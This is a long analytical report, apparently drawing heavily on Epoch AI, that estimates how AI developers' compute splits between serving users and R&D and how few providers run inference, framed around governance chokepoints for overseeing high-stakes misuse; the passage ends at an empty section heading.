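# How much AI compute goes to inference, and how few providers run it

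## What inference is, who runs it, and what has to be estimated

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer in a chat window or a piece of software. During training, which comes first, a developer feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it does its tasks well. Both run on the same kinds of chip, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia along with in-house designs such as Google's. The owner of a hundred thousand GPUs can use them for training one month and inference the next, so an outsider cannot tell from the number of chips which they are being used for.

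Training a model can itself involve inference. Developers now improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a large number of attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that for INTELLECT-2, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute (computing power) as the machines updating the parameters. This report therefore uses "serving" to mean inference that a company does for users or customers. A developer's R&D compute is what it uses for experiments, data generation and training, including the final training run that produces the released version.

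### Serving a request

Language models process text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. When a request arrives, the chips first process all the tokens of the prompt together, a stage called prefill. They store intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that later steps do not have to repeat the work. In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token requires another pass through the model and another read of the cache, and each pass must wait for the previous one to finish.

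The two stages strain different parts of the hardware. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that prefill resembles training: the chips have many calculations to do at once, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the chips must fetch the model's active parameters from memory for every token and do very little arithmetic with each parameter, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Chip design has made this mismatch worse. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rose 17-fold.

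Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured the same split on Nvidia A100 chips. Prefill kept the processor cores busy, while decode depended on memory bandwidth. Their results also show that memory, though usually the limit, is not always. With a small model and answers fixed at 128 tokens, decode took most of the time for short prompts, but prefill took more once prompts exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A job that reads a long document and returns one sentence therefore spends most of its time on arithmetic.

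Providers reduce the waste in decode by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short prompts:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the arithmetic speed and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters, which does not depend on *b* because one fetch serves the whole batch. The right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with every request added. The two terms are equal at *b* = *pC*/(2*B*). Up to that batch size, extra requests add almost nothing to the total cost. Beyond it, they slow down the whole batch and no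 longer reduce the cost per request.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware), on a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Over a thousand-token answer, fetching them takes about 870 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one user or several hundred. Each user with an 8,000-token prompt adds about half a millisecond of cache reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. At about 870 simultaneous users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters and caches. By this calculation, a full batch takes about 1.5 times as long as a batch of one and yields about 870 times as many tokens, so the rack produces about 580 times as many tokens per second. Actual racks produce less. When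 Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs of a sister model, its estimate of a rack's output fell by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second.

Batching reaches its limit sooner when conversations are long, because users can share one fetch of the parameters but each needs a separate cache, which the chips must reread at every step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that at 128,000 tokens of context, a model built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need 618 gigabytes of cache for one user, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself. Later designs have much smaller caches. At the same context length, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 43 gigabytes of cache for one user and 140 gigabytes for the model.

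This gives large providers a cost advantage. Someone who rents a rack to hold one conversation pays for hundreds of places in the batch and uses one, while a busy provider fills them with paying customers. Their advantage is smaller over an operator who has hundreds of tasks to run in parallel and can fill the batch alone. That matters for self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, without a model provider.

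### Why serving spreads more easily than training

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and must then combine their results before any can continue. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates what this would require across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The sites would have to synchronise about every five seconds, and to do so in a quarter of a second they would need links of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Training across distant sites is therefore feasible for a company that can lay its own fibre. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer single campuses while they can find the power, because long links add points of failure and considerable engineering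 work.

The obstacle is far greater over the ordinary internet. At typical home upload speeds, the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Researchers have cut the traffic several hundredfold, mainly by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges. Even so, the largest models trained this way by the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, according to Epoch AI.

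Serving needs no such exchange between sites, so a copy of the model in Ohio can answer a prompt without contacting a copy in Frankfurt. Ben Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Latitude Media's *Will inference move to the edge?* that one GPU, or perhaps eight in a single machine, probably handles a given prompt. The biggest models need more (the Kimi example fills a rack of 72), but a rack is still a tiny part of a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips. The delay from distance matters little for chatbots, because their users already wait seconds for a reply, but robots and self-driving cars will need faster replies.

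Cloud companies routinely use this freedom. Amazon's cloud documentation page *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* describes how a request made in one Region (Amazon's term for a group of data centres) goes automatically to another that has capacity. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which regional schedulers send requests to whichever data centre keeps emissions low and still answers fast enough. Inference may also run at much smaller sites. The American Public Power Association reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, Nvidia and two partners are studying inference data centres of 5 to 20 megawatts, placed at or near substations with spare power.

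A count of buildings is therefore a poor guide for oversight, because a few companies can own inference capacity spread across many locations. Amazon may serve a customer from any of a dozen places, but it is still one company with one set of accounts and one routing system.

### The layers a request crosses

Running an AI model to answer a person's question involves up to six roles. For example, a firm's customer-service software might use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The software reaches the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that someone else runs. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Amazon can process the request in any of its supported commercial Regions. The request involves three companies, and Amazon fills four of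 the six roles. For comparison, the right-hand column of the table shows a ChatGPT request run in Abilene, Texas, at a very large data centre that OpenAI uses.

| Layer | What the company does | Claude through Bedrock | ChatGPT at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Owns the processors | Amazon | Oracle |
| Data centre operator | Runs the building, power and cooling | Amazon | Crusoe |
| Cloud company | Rents out computing capacity | Amazon | Oracle |
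| Model provider | Receives the request and returns the answer | Amazon | OpenAI |
| Model developer | Trains the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Application | Supplies the software that the user sees | The firm | OpenAI |

The Abilene column draws on two sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center* reports that Crusoe operates the site and Oracle leases it for 15 years, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. Most of the leading developers likewise use chips that another company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, whereas Google and Meta own the fleets their in-house developers use. For some of its products, Google fills all six rows.

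The arrangements also change quickly, and some are between competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs that belongs to SpaceX, which also owns the rival AI developer xAI, as Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), so at least part of the benefit goes to serving. Two identical questions to Claude may therefore run on chips with different owners, so an estimate of who owns the chips can't be used as an estimate of who answers the requests.

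### Units

Abilene also shows that the size of one site can be stated in several ways. The developers planned room for up to 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI put its size in November 2026 at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion in capital cost.

A chip count measures physical objects that have owners and can be inspected, but it treats a new chip and one several times slower as equal. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. It leaves out memory, which is a serious gap for inference because decode can't use all of a chip's advertised arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth don't always rise together, even between neighbouring products. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic speed than the GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth.

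Companies and utilities disclose power, in megawatts or gigawatts, more readily than other measures, but it misses gains in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew nearly tenfold in power over 2024 and 2025 and about seventeenfold in H100 equivalents. Sums of money appear in financial filings and cover every kind of chip, but a sum may be a building cost, a year's rent or a customer's bill, and prices differ between buyers.

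Only token counts measure the output of inference, but published totals often combine prompts with answers and small models with large ones. The compute needed per token also depends heavily on the length of the text before it. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second from a Kimi-sized model with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

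### The oversight question

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could oversee advanced AI through the companies that supply computing power, which would keep records of large customers, verify some of what they do and, in some cases, cut them off. The proposal covers both training and deployment, but it leaves aside services that offer access to a ready-made model. Those services may be the better place to monitor inference, since they receive the requests.

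This report focuses on high-stakes inference, meaning inference whose misuse or failure could contribute to severe, large-scale harm. A chokepoint is an organisation or layer through which so much inference passes that oversight there would reach most of it. Coverage is the share of high-stakes inference that passes through a chokepoint in a form that can be observed there. A chokepoint that handles a large share of all inference may still have low coverage.

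Judging whether a few chokepoints would be enough requires knowing how much inference there is, apart from the R&D compute that shares its chips. It also requires knowing which companies run the hardware, which run the models, and in which countries, because a government can compel only the companies within its reach. Some inference runs outside the large clouds and model providers, and how much that matters depends on how little inference a serious misuse needs. If one rack for a few weeks were enough, there would be ample room for misuse in the remaining 5% even if a few companies ran 95% of the world's inference. For requests that do pass through a large provider, we also need to know what the provider can see of them, and whether that would be enough to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

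## Estimating how one developer divides its compute

An outsider can estimate how a developer splits its chips between R&D and serving by estimating the fleet's size from its power draw or what the developer pays for it, converting that figure to H100e, and dividing the fleet in proportion to the company's spending on each activity. For OpenAI, the first two steps rest largely on the company's own disclosures. The last step is less reliable for every developer because it depends on leaked or partial accounts and on how each company defines research.

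### From power or spending to chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing capacity represented at each year's end: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) first considers whether the 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment or whole sites, where cooling and other overheads add between 10% and 70%. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only equipment, partly because OpenAI would otherwise have little more than a million H100e, which looks too low. Its central estimate for the equipment is 1,950 megawatts, which allows for rounding and possible errors in OpenAI's own count.

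The next step is to estimate the mix of chips, since newer ones do more work per watt. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. Including the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast. A 1,950-megawatt fleet would amount to 1.34 million H100e if it held only H100s, and 2.36 million if it held only GB200s. Using Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

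The second method starts from the cloud bill. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{spending per year}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

The spending rate must be the year-end rate, because a fast-growing fleet costs far more in December than in January. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from reported cloud computing spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI, reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 leads to an estimate of 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

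The two OpenAI results differ by only 6% and start from different evidence, so the total is probably about right. The closeness is partly luck, since the methods disagree more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power method, which needs fewer assumptions because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year's end.

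Anthropic's total for the end of 2025 is less certain. The power figure, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Roughly half of that capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The spending figures fit poorly with this estimate, because Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power at the end of the year but spent only 42% as much over the year. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain the gap, or the two companies may count different things. Evidence for a large fleet comes from a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates held 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the time.

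Google DeepMind's compute has to be estimated differently, because DeepMind uses chips that its parent company owns. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025, assumes that 69% were installed and running, and assigns DeepMind 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. The 46% involves a good deal of guesswork, so the interval is wide, at 1.01 to 2.55 million.

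All these totals count the chips available to a developer. Some of those chips are idle at any moment, and Epoch AI does not try to estimate how many.

### Dividing the fleet by cost

The evidence on OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 comes from documents that the company showed investors that September and that journalists later saw. The documents, which relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which doubles research to $2 billion and brings R&D compute, including training, to $5 billion. Inference would then be 26% of the total, or 29% if one rounds $1.8 billion up to $2 billion. Counting only the $1 billion for research would raise the share to 31%, and assuming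 three years instead of two would lower it to 23%.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, equivalent to about 900,000 H100e. That was half of the company's compute spending, and the other half presumably went to serving. OpenAI's audited accounts for the year, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, offer a loose check on the total. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft. That is about the size of the reported compute bill, although OpenAI also rents from other companies and may pay Microsoft for other things. If the split is right, spending on serving more than quadrupled in a year while R&D compute grew by 60%.

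Anthropic's split for 2025 has to be estimated from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Epoch AI, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion, its revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%. Direct costs were therefore 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. If all of that was compute, serving took 40% of a $6.8 billion total. If some of it went to other direct costs, such as customer support, the share was smaller.

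Those numbers were company projections from December 2025, but later evidence supports them. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend another $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because Sacra's figures imply about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

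Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Both spent a far smaller proportion on serving.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
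| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese figures understate how much people use the two companies' models, because both companies publish most of their models and others can run them at their own expense. The comparison between the American companies has a similar but smaller problem, because Anthropic pays for the copies of Claude that cloud companies host, while OpenAI's bill leaves out the copies of its models that Microsoft runs. The evidence for DeepMind is even weaker. Based on Alphabet's accounts, DeepMind may use about a million H100e for R&D, which would leave a little over a third of its estimated fleet for serving.

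Multiplying serving's share of compute spending by the size of the fleet gives an estimate of the chips used for serving. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, half of 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000. This assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute for serving as for research, and that the average split over the year still held in December. Serving appears to have grown faster than research over the two years of figures, in which case its share in December would have been higher than the annual average.

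### How little of R&D is the final training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, data generation, and models the companies never released.

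The R&D totals come from the companies' accounts, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most runs from the number of calculations involved:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at 25% utilisation, takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models that came out one quarter later, since a company pays for the compute months before it releases the model.

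The cost of an individual run is hard to estimate. For GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI run in the comparison, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. The lowest values give a total of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion, so the finding that final runs were a minority does not depend on using a mid-range estimate. MiniMax's higher percentage is due in large part to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, its figure falls to 12.2%.

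These are shares of spending. Chips used for experiments tend to sit idle between jobs or after failures, so the final runs' share of the calculations performed is probably somewhat larger than their share of spending.

### The split in 2026

Both American companies have since grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also cites testimony from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times that of 2025. That total covers both research and serving.

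Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate from the prospectus that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the same period.

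The serving share seems to have fallen from 40% to below 33%, which is surprising because revenue in those six months was about three and a half times that of the whole of 2025. Some of the fall may come from a difference in sources, since the earlier share was inferred from a reported gross margin and the later one is based on the company's own filing. If the two are comparable, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute rose from about $1.70 to at least $5.40.

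Revenue is therefore a poor guide to the split. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That compute spending includes training, and by Downing's account most of the compute was still going to R&D, so the rise does not show that chips moved from research to paying customers.

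In the third quarter the expense reached $9.863 billion. Sacra gives only this total and warns that it covers more than serving, so we can't derive a gross margin from it. We also can't simply apply the first-half share, because the quarter was unusual. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took on $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which the company says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Serving took at least 51% of the quarter's expense if all of that compute went to customers and at most 49% if it all went to research, and the total is compatible with either.

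The short-term contracts also make the conversion from dollars to chips unreliable. Cloud contracts in 2025 cost about $1.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $5 billion would pay for 1.5 million H100e for a quarter, but only half as many at twice the price. The difference, about 760,000 H100e, is well over half of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet's power capacity would be a better guide to its size in late 2026.

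### Inference inside R&D

The split so far has been between serving and R&D, but much of R&D is inference rather than training. Developers run models to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, to write synthetic data (text or code on which they then train other models), and to evaluate new versions before release. They also give their own researchers agents that write code and carry out experiments. This inference normally counts as R&D because it doesn't serve customers.

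Internal use seems to be growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. That use is measured by what it would have cost at API prices, which isn't the same as the compute behind it, and growth at that pace can't last long. Even so, internal use was negligible in the 2024 accounts and may no longer be.

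How far reclassifying this work would move the numbers depends on *f*, the fraction of R&D compute that is really inference. For Anthropic in 2025, with $2.7 billion for serving and $4.1 billion for R&D:

$$\text{inference share} = \frac{2.7 + 4.1f}{6.8}$$

Suppose that reinforcement learning took half of Anthropic's R&D compute, and that four fifths of that went to generating attempts, as reported for INTELLECT-2. Then *f* is 0.4, and $1.64 billion moves from R&D to inference. Inference rises from 40% of the total to 64%, while serving stays at 40%. Both inputs are only illustrative, because INTELLECT-2 was a small project by comparison and Anthropic's mix may be quite different. But inference passes half of Anthropic's compute once *f* exceeds 17%, and half of OpenAI's 2024 compute once *f* exceeds 32%.

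Two people can therefore look at the same accounts and disagree about whether most AI compute is inference without either being wrong. The share of compute used to serve customers is the relevant one for misuse by outsiders, since customers cannot send prompts into a training run. Inference inside the developer matters because an agent with access to the company's own systems could fail or do harm there. Reclassifying this internal inference does not increase the number of organisations involved, because the developer already controls the chips.

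The label can also depend on which company is counting. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. Anthropic generated those answers by serving Claude, and MiniMax then used them in its research.

The division also isn't fixed from week to week. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, describes software that lets the company move chips between model development, internal use and customers. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, an annual split is an average of a division that the developer can change at will.

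### The argument for rough parity

There is a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to use similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the apparent coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference and one training run used nearly the same amount of compute. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, when developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Each training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, because training also involves calculating how to change the parameters.

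The proposed explanation is that a developer can reach the same performance in two ways. It can train a smaller model on more data, which takes more compute at the start and less for each answer. Or it can use less compute for training and have the model reason longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose ten times more training compute cuts inference compute to a tenth with no loss of quality. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 of each, and cut its total from 101 units to 20.

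The exchange rate need not be one for one. Say that multiplying training compute *T* by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute *I* by 10^α. If it moves a fraction *t* of that distance, its total becomes:

$$10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I$$

A developer that has already found the cheapest combination gains nothing from a tiny move in either direction, so the slope of this expression at *t* = 0 must be zero. That gives β*T* = α*I*, and hence:

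$$\frac{I}{T+I} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With α = 2 and β = 1, the best split of 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. If the developer started with 150 units for each, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and lowering inference by 0.2 would reduce the total to 283 units. If it started with 200 and 100, the same changes would raise the total to 315. One use would get ten times as much compute as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it.

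The evidence on the exchange rate comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimates how much training and inference compute each known technique can trade. Training a smaller model for longer can trade 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 of inference. Repeated sampling, when answers are easy to check, spans 3 orders of magnitude of training and 6 of inference. Treating these spans as constant exchange rates is crude, but the formula then gives an inference share of 63% for the first technique and 33% for the second. The other techniques for which the review gives figures fall in between.

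Epoch AI's argument assumes that the developer can move compute freely between training and inference, knows demand in advance, and wants to reach a given quality with the least total compute. It also assumes that the developer can still reduce inference compute by using more compute for training. If a developer has already made its models as efficient to run as it knows how, and demand keeps rising, inference compute can outgrow training compute without limit.

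At first sight, most of the reported splits roughly fit an even division between serving and R&D. Serving took 26% to 50% of compute at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic in 2025. MiniMax's share was 21%, which left just under four times as much for everything else. Z.ai is the exception, having spent twenty times as much on R&D as on serving.

But *T* in the derivation is the compute that trains the model people use, which is closer to the final run than to all R&D. Denain and Wu's percentages allow a second test, comparing serving with final runs alone. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs and $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, so inference was 79% of the two combined. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs over a year and $38 million on serving over nine months. Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs over a year and $9 million on serving over six months. For all three, including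 Z.ai, the two amounts are now within a factor of ten of each other. These results fit the argument better, but the prediction is easy to meet because it allows inference to be anywhere from 9% to 91% of the total. It is too broad to determine whether a particular developer's serving share is 30% or 60%.

Growth also complicates the comparison, because a developer pays for research before it can serve the resulting model. If its spending on serving triples every year, and it spends as much on R&D this year as it will on serving next year, then serving is only a quarter of this year's total, even though R&D and serving cost the same for each generation of models. OpenAI's serving share in 2024 was close to that, at 26%, and its $5 billion of R&D compute that year preceded about $8 billion of serving in 2025. By the same arithmetic, the serving share would rise towards half if growth slowed,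 even if the balance of costs for each model stayed the same.

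## Estimating the split for all AI compute

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation took one quarter on average, about 16 million H100e were running, the total sold by the end of September. If it took two quarters, about 12 million were running.

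There is little evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, some time before the cloud company receives it. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter in its reference case.

### What five developers use

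Epoch AI has estimated the compute available to five frontier developers, companies that train models near the leading edge. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, its medians for the end of 2025 total 4.5 million H100e. Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) adds 1 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 615,000, which brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If half of that compute served users, frontier serving took about 3 million H100e:

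$$\frac{6.1 \times 0.5}{16} = 19\%$$

All three inputs are uncertain. Adding up the low ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals gives a total of 4.3 million for the developers, and adding up the high ends gives 8.8 million, although the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Meta's is wide, from 606,000 to 1.64 million, because outsiders don't know how the company divides its chips between frontier AI and its other businesses.

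The serving share is closer to a guess. The estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is half. Anthropic's share was about 40% and DeepMind's was perhaps a little over a third. Weighting the three by fleet size gives 43%. There is no comparable evidence for Meta or SpaceXAI. The table shows frontier serving as a share of the world's operating chips under different assumptions.

| Operating chips | 30% serving | 43% serving | 50% serving | 60% serving |
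|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e (no delay) | 9% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| 16 million H100e (one quarter) | 11% | 16% | 19% | 23% |
| 12 million H100e (two quarters) | 15% | 22% | 26% | 31% |

The bottom row is slightly too high. A longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at DeepMind, whose estimate assumes that Google had installed 69% of the chips it owned.

The table leaves out some of the compute that cloud companies use to run copies of frontier models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models might add 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total, and that hosted copies of Claude might add a similar percentage to Anthropic's. At 25% each, the copies would use another 730,000 H100e and bring frontier serving to 24% of the operating stock. Some of this compute may be counted twice, since Anthropic pays for the hosted copies of Claude.

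Token counts suggest that far fewer chips could serve the same users. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including prompts. If there are eight prompt tokens for every output token, that comes to 560 million output tokens a second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of total AI computing power, could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second running a model the size of Kimi K2.6. All the world's traffic would therefore have needed less than 3% of their capacity, or about 8% if every prompt were 128,000 tokens long.

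Much of the gap probably comes from the calculation's assumption that every rack is full at every hour. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test in which one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems produced 48,929 output tokens a second while handling 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, the same class of machine produced 804. A provider that keeps enough racks ready for its busiest hour will run many of them half empty for the rest of the day. The leading closed models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6. The 19% covers the chips that developers set aside for serving, including any spare capacity.

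### What the other 10 million do

If 16 million H100e were operating, nearly 10 million were outside the five developers' fleets. Some of these were in other divisions of Google and Meta. Under the assumptions behind the DeepMind estimate, Google had about 3.5 million H100e installed, which leaves 1.9 million for its other divisions. Meta owned about 2.3 million, of which at most 1.3 million were outside its frontier division.

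A good deal of that capacity runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. Each time someone opens or scrolls a feed, a recommender scores thousands of candidate items based on what that person has watched or clicked on, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Epoch AI notes that the systems behind Instagram are now large transformers, the type of neural network that language models also use. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders in mid-2025, before it gave frontier AI priority. Meta attributed to its recommenders much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

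About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half is hard to classify as inference or other work, because Google Cloud serves Gemini, Google's own family of models, to businesses and also rents chips to outside customers. Those customers may use the chips to train models, serve them or run experiments.

That leaves almost 7 million H100e elsewhere. Epoch AI does not break this compute down, but names the likely candidates: smaller language-model developers, companies that serve open-weight models, and models for images, audio, video, biology and robotics. It also knows little about the frontier projects inside Microsoft and Amazon, which could be large.

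Much of this work is inference, and some of it may be on an enormous scale. Most of it matters little for oversight of high-stakes misuse, because a model that ranks videos can't produce instructions for attacking a power grid. The main exceptions are the hosted copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the more capable open-weight models and some biological models. A regulator monitoring all AI inference would spend much of its effort on feeds and advertisements.

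### Where the popular percentages come from

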